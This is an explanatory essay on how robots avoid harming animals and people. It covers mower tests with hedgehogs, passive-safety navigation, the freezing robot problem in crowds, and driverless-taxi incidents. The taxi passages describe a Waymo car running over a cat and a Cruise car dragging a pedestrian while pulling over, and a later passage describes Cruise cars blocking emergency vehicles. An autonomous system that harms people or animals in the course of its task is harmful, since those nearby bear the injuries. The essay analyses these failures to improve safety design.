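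This is the better method, but it had little data. The team did not measure the hedgehogs' height in 2020, so the analysis of features left out all of that year's runs. Of the 19 models in the second round, only two had fixed blades. The estimated odds of injury were about 3.6 times as high with rear-wheel drive (*b* = 1.27, standard error 0.83), but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 18. The second study therefore gives no strong reason to think that the features are useless. A shopper would still do better to look up the results for a particular model, since the Honda that injured 8 of 9 hedgehogs had pivoting blades.

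### What a carcass can't do

A dead hedgehog can't run away, curl up or tense its muscles. In the second round, the team ran 12 tests with frozen carcasses, which are at least firm, and found no clear difference from thawed ones, though so few tests could easily fail to reveal one. A carcass is also cold. This probably didn't affect the results, since none of the tested mowers is listed as having a thermal sensor, but a machine like HAPPY HEDGEHOG could fail a test with a carcass and still stop for a live animal.

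Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023), in *Facing Danger*, tested how live hedgehogs behave by placing 50 rehabilitated animals, twice each, in front of a mower with its blades removed. The mower approached at 38 centimetres a second, and someone stopped it half a metre away, or a metre away for the first ten animals. In 43 of the 100 encounters, the hedgehog stayed exactly as the team had placed it, upright with its head tucked in. It ran away in 15 and curled up in one. In the rest, it stayed upright but moved its head or turned.

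Most hedgehogs stand still, although they can run at up to 50 metres a minute, more than twice this mower's speed of about 23. Some might have fled in the last half metre. The hedgehogs were more timid at the second encounter, which could mean that a harmless bump teaches them to keep away. But most were hand-raised juveniles, and adults reacted more cautiously.

The team used these results to propose a standard safety test with 3D-printed dummies in place of carcasses. The mower would make 60 runs at each of two sizes of dummy. A mower that never did worse than flip the dummy would earn a label saying it was safe for hedgehogs. One that drove onto a dummy would get no label, and one that injured a dummy would fail. Rasmussen and colleagues hoped that CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, would include the test in its rules for mowers. In December 2023 the test was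 still a proposal. The dummy was unfinished, and the team said the procedure had to be validated before CENELEC adopted it.

Even a perfect result would leave some risk. If a mower injures a hedgehog with probability *q* each time it hits one, its chance of 60 clean runs is (1 − *q*)^60, which is still 5% when *q* is about 4.9%. By the same standard, *q* could be as high as 26% for a mower with only 10 clean runs, such as the Gardena in 2020. The test also leaves out the juveniles under 200 grams that no mower detected, because the smaller dummy represents a hedgehog old enough to live independently.

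### Victims that hide

Tests show what happens when a mower reaches a hedgehog, but not how often this happens. *Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany* (Berger, 2023) covers 370 hedgehogs with cuts, reported over 16 months, mostly by rescue centres. At least 175 died or had to be put down, 59% of those whose fate was known. Only 121 had wounds clearly less than 12 hours old. Another 54 had wounds that had already healed, so they had probably been injured weeks or months earlier.

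An injured hedgehog hides in the bushes, since foxes and crows look for weak animals. If it dies there, scavengers soon remove the body. Mowers often run at night with nobody watching, so the owner may see no sign of the injury in the morning. Even a hedgehog that reaches a rescue centre may go uncounted. Several large centres told Berger that they were too busy looking after hedgehogs to fill in reports.

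Nobody knows how many cases are missing. If people found half of all injured hedgehogs and reported every one, 370 reports would represent 740 injuries. If they found one in five and reported a quarter of those, the total would be 7,400. The reports also can't show how many of the injuries came from robots, since string trimmers and scythes cut hedgehogs too. Berger compared the number of fresh injuries found on different days of the week, because German noise rules forbid most garden machines on Sundays but allow robotic mowers, which are quieter. The number didn't drop on Sundays, which fits the theory that robots cause many of the injuries. But the differences between days were small enough to be chance, and people spend more time in their gardens at weekends, which gives them more opportunity to find a hedgehog.

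A maker that waits for complaints will therefore hear about only a fraction of the harm, and the fraction is probably smallest for the animals that are hardest to see. Harm to insects must be among the least reported, because there are no rescue centres for beetles and a beetle that goes through a mower leaves no recognisable remains.

### A cat under a taxi

KitKat, a tabby cat who lived in a shop on 16th Street in San Francisco, had an unusually good chance of being noticed. Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a driverless taxi belonging to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, ran over him outside the shop. Witnesses tried to help him, but he died soon afterwards. Three days later, Waymo said that a cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away", the local news site Mission Local (2025) reported. In December, Mission Local (2025) described security video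 from the shop that shows KitKat under the car for about 25 seconds before it drove off.

The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) adds an account from Meg Brigman, who saw the cat go under the front of the car. She crouched and tried to coax him out, but he retreated towards the back. Waymo's spokeswoman said the car left once the pedestrian had moved out of its path. A rear tyre then hit the cat. The spokeswoman confirmed that Waymo's cars have no sensors underneath, and pointed out that human drivers can't see the road below them either.

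A sensor under the car is the obvious remedy, and both Brigman and KitKat's owner asked for one, but the car might not have needed it. Two witnesses told Mission Local that KitKat sat in front of the car for about seven seconds before he walked under it. If the car's sensors recorded him there, software that tracked animals could have inferred that he was probably still underneath, since he had not come out. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether the sensors recorded him.

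Brigman's behavior was also evidence that something was under the car. She thinks a human driver who saw someone kneeling and peering under the car would have stopped to ask what was wrong. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies automotive technology, told The New York Times that people draw this kind of inference all the time but it sounds hard for an automated system. Brigman also had no quick way to report the problem. Passengers can press a button to reach a person, but someone outside has to scan a code that leads to a web page with contact details.

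Hutler and colleagues are working on software, called moral-scene assessment, that might eventually make such inferences. Computer vision first identifies the objects and people in view. The software then consults a "harm ontology", a network of facts linking the properties of things to the ways those things can hurt someone. A thing is dangerous here only in relation to someone vulnerable to it. A mower blade, for example, is a hazard to a hedgehog in the grass but not to a stone. The software must also decide which harms the robot is responsible for, which depends on the robot's task and abilities. A care robot that can't climb stairs isn't responsible for preventing a fall upstairs, but it might be responsible for calling an ambulance if it hears someone fall.

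Most of their examples concern people, though they say the duty to do no harm covers "other relevant creatures". For KitKat, the difficulty would have come in the first step. A harm ontology could easily link tyres to cats, but that link doesn't help if no cat is in view. To protect him, the software would also need to include facts such as that cats shelter under parked cars and that people crouch to look at them.

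A no-kill rule forbids KitKat's death whether or not a human driver would have caused it. Waymo's defenders say that human drivers kill hundreds of animals in San Francisco every year, and that many would not have looked under the car either. That is a fair point about the choice between a robot taxi and an ordinary one, but it doesn't affect whether the car broke the rule. KitKat's death made international headlines because the neighbourhood knew him well and people saw the car hit him, whereas a rat's death in the same place would probably have gone unreported.

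### Seeing the animal or softening the blow

A maker can try to detect animals sooner or to ensure that hitting them does no harm. Rasmussen and colleagues regard avoiding all contact as the ideal, but their proposed label would accept a mower that nudges or flips a hedgehog. This seems sensible, because in two rounds of tests the mowers detected a hedgehog in advance at most once, and probably not even then, whereas several models regularly bumped into hedgehogs without hurting them. A gentle mower also protects animals that its designers never thought of, since it doesn't need to distinguish animals from objects, and it works just as well in the dark.

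The method's limits depend on the machine's weight and the animal's fragility. A bump that a hedgehog survives may crush a frog, and a blade that folds away when it hits a hedgehog's spines may not fold when it hits a caterpillar, which offers less resistance. A mower could probably avoid harming insects in a lawn only by not cutting the grass. The method is more practical indoors, since Bendel's separate container would spare any small animal that survived the suction, whether or not the robot recognised it. A strict owner might prefer the container to three tests for ladybirds.

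Owners can also keep the machine and the animals apart. Rasmussen and colleagues advise them to mow only in daylight and to check the lawn first for hedgehogs, young hares, fledglings and amphibians. Berger wants robots banned from mowing at night, and German campaigners have petitioned for such a ban without success. Daylight mowing needs no new sensor and would protect most hedgehogs, but it does nothing for animals active by day, and an owner checking the lawn could easily miss a bee on a clover flower.

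Designers have less choice with a car, because nobody can make a loaded tyre harmless to a cat. They have to make the car detect when an animal may be underneath, then wait or make enough noise to drive the animal out before moving.

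## Whether stopping is safe: robots among people they cannot see

Making a driverless taxi wait for a cat to come out from underneath assumes that a stationary machine hurts nobody. Many roboticists make the same assumption. They now try to guarantee only that a robot will have stopped by the time a collision happens, rather than that it will never be in one. This is far easier to prove, but a stopped robot can still block an ambulance or rest its wheel on somebody's leg.

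### Why nobody can promise to avoid every collision

A robot may be certain to crash well before it touches anything. *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall two metres away. It will hit the wall in about seven hundredths of a second, and neither braking nor steering can prevent that. In *Inevitable collision states* (2004), the roboticists Fraichard and Asama introduced the term "inevitable collision state" for a state in which the robot will eventually hit something whatever it does next. The state includes the robot's speed as well as its position, so the same spot is harmless at walking pace.

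To avoid collisions altogether, a robot has to stay out of all these states, so it must know where everything around it will go. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) states that this knowledge of the future must be complete and, in some cases, have no time limit. Other researchers have proved that a robot can avoid every collision under special conditions, such as when it can move several times faster than anything else, but a garden robot is slower than a cyclist.

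Limited sight makes things worse, because someone may be standing behind the hedge. The cautious approach is to assume that a person could come from any point the robot can't see, in any direction, at full speed. The places that person could reach form a disc around the hidden point, and the disc grows with time. Suppose the robot can see two metres in every direction and people walk at 1.5 metres per second. After 1.3 seconds, the discs cover everything it could see, including where it stands. It can't guarantee that any path will be clear, or that nobody will walk into it if it stays put. Better sensors only delay this. If the robot could see 80 metres and the fastest objects moved at 15 metres per second, the discs would reach it in just over five seconds.

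A designer can use probabilities instead of worst cases. Fraichard says that most self-driving cars do this, but that it can only reduce the risk of a collision, not guarantee that none will happen. The designer then has the difficult task of choosing a risk threshold.

### Being at rest when it happens

Fraichard's motto is "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing." Passive safety is the guarantee that a robot will be at rest if a collision happens. To provide it, the robot only has to look ahead for as long as it takes to brake. Bouraine and colleagues built a navigation program that does this by repeating four steps:

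1. It lists movements the robot could make in the next fraction of a second. The list always includes the first part of a braking manoeuvre that the program has already found to be clear.
2. It predicts where each movement would take the robot, while the discs around hidden points grow.
3. It keeps a movement only if the robot would hit nothing on the way and could still brake to a halt afterwards before anything could reach it.
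4. It picks one of the remaining movements.

If the robot has a clear way to brake now, it will always have one, because after the first part of that manoeuvre it can still carry out the rest. The calculation needs to consider only the edge of the robot's view, because anything hidden has to cross that edge before it reaches the robot.

Bouraine and colleagues tested the program in simulation. In one test, 22 discs moved without reacting to anything, and the robot was at rest whenever one hit it. In another, a moving object approached the robot from the front while a fixed one stood behind it. The robot slowed down, reversed until it was next to the fixed object, and had stopped by the time the moving object hit it after seven seconds. The robot had no destination in either test. The team had to make the program favour movement, since the simplest way to be passively safe is to brake and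 never move again.

If every moving thing were passively safe, there would be no collisions, because a collision needs at least one party to be moving. That is a good reason to require passive safety of every robot in a warehouse. The requirement helps less in a garden, where it doesn't cover cyclists and toads, which can still run into a stopped robot.

### How fast a robot can go past a hedge

Passive safety sets a speed limit. Suppose a robot is travelling at speed *v* towards the edge of its view, a distance *D* away. It takes a time *t* to react and then brakes at a rate *a*. A hidden person may walk towards it at speed *w* throughout. The robot will have stopped before they meet if

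*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *w*(*t* + *v*/*a*) ≤ *D*

The first term is the distance the robot covers before it reacts, the second is its braking distance, and the third is how far the person walks in the meantime. Solving for the highest speed gives

*v* = √((*at* + *w*)² + 2*a*(*D* − *wt*)) − (*at* + *w*)

With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the limits in metres per second are:

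| Clear view | Hidden things stand still | A hidden person walks at 1.5 | A hidden child runs at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 m | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 5 m | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

When the robot can see two metres ahead, allowing for someone walking toward it roughly halves its permitted speed. At 1.3 metres per second the robot needs 0.7 metres to stop, and the walker covers the other 1.3 metres in that time. If wet grass halves the braking rate, the limit falls to 0.8 metres per second.

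The formula also applies to insects. If a camera can detect a beetle only within 10 centimetres, the robot must travel no faster than about 0.35 metres per second to stop in time.

### What passive safety leaves out

The guarantee covers only the robot's own motion. A robot could roll out from behind a hedge and stop two metres in front of a cyclist. If she is riding at 5 metres per second, takes a second to react and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, she needs about 9.2 metres to stop, so she hits the robot. The robot has still kept its guarantee, because it was stationary when she hit it. Bouraine and colleagues mention a stronger standard, passive friendly safety, under which the other party must also have had time to stop or avoid the collision. To meet this standard, the robot needs to estimate how quickly people react and brake. It also has to assume that they can see it and don't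 want to hit it.

Passive safety also can't protect a beetle that the software has mistaken for gravel. Fraichard separates such perception errors from reasoning errors, and his research deals only with reasoning. His example of a perception error is a fatal crash in May 2016 in which a car's camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky.

Bouraine and colleagues make the less obvious assumption that the robot "looks around itself", so that the space it occupies lies within its view. The Waymo taxi that killed KitKat did not meet this condition because it had no sensors underneath. The team's definition also counts any robot at rest as passively safe, even if it is touching something. In the simulation with two objects, the robot drives on once the collision is over, and the team assumes that the moving object somehow passes through it, but in a real collision the victim may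 still be there.

### The freezing robot

In a crowd, a robot that must always be able to stop safely may be unable to do anything but stop. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem in their 2010 paper *Unfreezing the Robot*. According to the abstract, reproduced in the laboratory blog post *Lab Meeting November 15, 2010* (fish60, 2010), once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classes every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. This could look much like the dithering of Winfield's ethical robot between two victims.

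Trautman and Krause argued that how well a robot predicts each person's movements has little to do with why it freezes. Uncertainty seems to be the obvious cause, because the further ahead the robot looks, the more places each person might be, until these places fill the room. If it is the cause, better predictions of each person should solve the problem.

A robot might try to enter a canteen while people stream out through the door. It might know exactly where each of them would walk if it stayed put, but if those paths left no gap, it would still wait. A person in the same position would start forward, and the others would make room. The robot mistakenly predicts their movements as if its own had no effect on them.

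Trautman and Krause's remedy was to predict the people and the robot together. Each predicted path bends to make room for the others, and the robot looks for a set of paths in which everyone gives way a little, then follows its own. This is closer to how people get through a crowd, but unlike passive safety, it relies on others to cooperate. Someone reading a phone may not step aside, and a blind person may not know there is a robot to avoid. Animals are even less reliable. Many hedgehogs don't move out of a mower's way, and there is no reason to expect that beetles would.

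A robot can avoid freezing by accepting some risk. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues found that a robot would have to stop and wait too often in a crowd if it avoided every inevitable collision state. They instead estimated the probability of a collision and let the robot keep moving when that probability was low enough. Their model also allowed obstacles to react to the robot.

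### Crowd navigation in 2026

Freezing remains an open problem. *TASC* (2026) attributes it to planners that don't model how people make room. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) accepts that planning without interaction can cause freezing in dense crowds, but studies such planners so that the robot does not depend on anyone else to avoid a collision.

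In much recent work, researchers train robots by trial and error in simulated crowds. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained a robot among 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians in an arena three metres square, then tested it with up to 21. With 21 pedestrians, about seven would be within a metre of the robot on average. The robot reached its goal in more than 99% of runs and did so without a collision in 86%, over 60 percentage points better than the other learned methods tested. A standard geometric method also avoided collisions well but froze much more often.

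This is impressive for such a dense crowd, but the robot failed to get through cleanly in about one run in seven. The simulated pedestrians also followed programmed rules, so the result doesn't show how the robot would manage with real people.

Zhang and colleagues also explain how a heavy penalty for collisions can teach a robot to freeze. To avoid this, they added a reward based on a score for each situation:

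Φ = −*w* · (distance to the goal) − η · (penalty for being close to people)

The extra reward for a step is γΦ(after) − Φ(before), where γ is a discount factor, so the robot is rewarded for getting nearer to its goal or further from people. The number *w* sets how much the distance to the goal matters. The multiplier η gets smaller as more people surround the robot, because otherwise the penalties would add up until it had no incentive to move. The penalty for coming close to any one person is therefore smaller in a crowd than in an otherwise empty corridor. People may behave this way too, but a strict no-kill rule must protect a person just as much when others are nearby.

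Other researchers have the robot use the way people already move. In *HiCrowd*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a robot that picks and follows a group of pedestrians going its way, while a second program keeps each short stretch of the route safe. It froze less often than the methods they compared it with. In some tests, they replayed recordings of real people, who could not make room for the robot, so the improvement there didn't depend on cooperation. In *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026), the robot instead estimates how cooperative each pedestrian is and adjusts how far ahead it plans. This is a sensible compromise, provided the robot doesn't mistake someone who hasn't seen it for someone who is about to step aside.

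### The car that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled over towards the side of the road, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 km/h and adding to her injuries from the two impacts.

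Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Their reports, published in January 2024, found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and so made the car pull over. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor crash because it clears the lane. One camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software failed to keep track of her.

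The car had therefore gathered evidence of the woman but did not use it. She was unobserved only in the sense that the software no longer represented her. A person who had just hit a pedestrian and could no longer see her would have had strong reason to think she was under the car. The taxi's software needed to make that inference, and the same inference might have saved KitKat two years later.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after this kind of crash. It later agreed to pay the US road safety regulator $1.5 million for submitting reports that left out the dragging. The omission mattered for safety as well as honesty, because other companies' cars also pull over after crashes, and their engineers needed to know how this could go wrong.

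### Cars that would not move

Staying put can hurt people too. One night in April 2022, a San Francisco fire engine on its way to a fire tried to pass a double-parked rubbish lorry by using the oncoming lane. A Cruise car was coming the other way. It stopped for the engine, as its designers intended, but did not reverse, and the engine could not get past until the lorry's driver ran back and moved it. The city told regulators that this slowed the response to a fire in which people were hurt, though nobody can say how much the delay affected their injuries.

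By August 2023, the city's fire department had recorded more than 50 cases that year of driverless cars interfering with its crews. That month it reported that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a patient who later died. Cruise disputed this, saying the ambulance had room to pass. Given the dispute, the case is weak evidence that a stopped car caused a death, but it shows how one could by delaying an ambulance.

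A car that always pulls over after a collision may drag someone, and a car that never moves may block an ambulance, so one rule about stopping can't solve both problems. The car needs to detect whether anyone is underneath, and if its sensors can't tell, a person needs to be able to look. Firefighters also need a quick way to move the car once someone has checked.

### When standing still does harm

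In the paralysis argument, the machine should stand still because stillness seems like the clearest example of allowing harm without doing it. But the Cruise car in front of the fire engine was in the way only because it had driven there. Warren Quinn's distinction between action and inaction suggests that the car merely allowed the delay, while counterfactual tests suggest that it caused the delay, since the engine would have got through if the car had never been on that street.

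The choice of baseline for an impact penalty leads to the same disagreement. If a designer measures the car's effects against doing nothing at this step, staying in the lane has no effect, so the penalty gives the car no reason to reverse. If the baseline is a world in which the car never set out, every minute of delay adds to the penalty. This second baseline is better for a machine that may stop in someone's way, even though it can reward offsetting in other cases.

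One way to apply this is to ask whether the victim would be better off if the robot weren't there. If a robot is blocking an ambulance, the patient inside would be better off, so the robot keeps causing harm by standing still, and a no-kill rule should cover a death that results. If a robot watches a thrush take a snail, the snail would be no better off without the robot, which has only failed to help. The test seems harsh on the Tin Woodman, since it would make him responsible for the deaths of the bees that attacked him.

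Even when standing still is harmful, moving may be worse. The stopped taxi was harming the woman under it, but driving away was the worst thing it could do. Similarly, if a garden robot has stopped with its wheel on a toad, turning the wheel in either direction could crush the animal. The robot should call its owner, who can lift the robot straight up.
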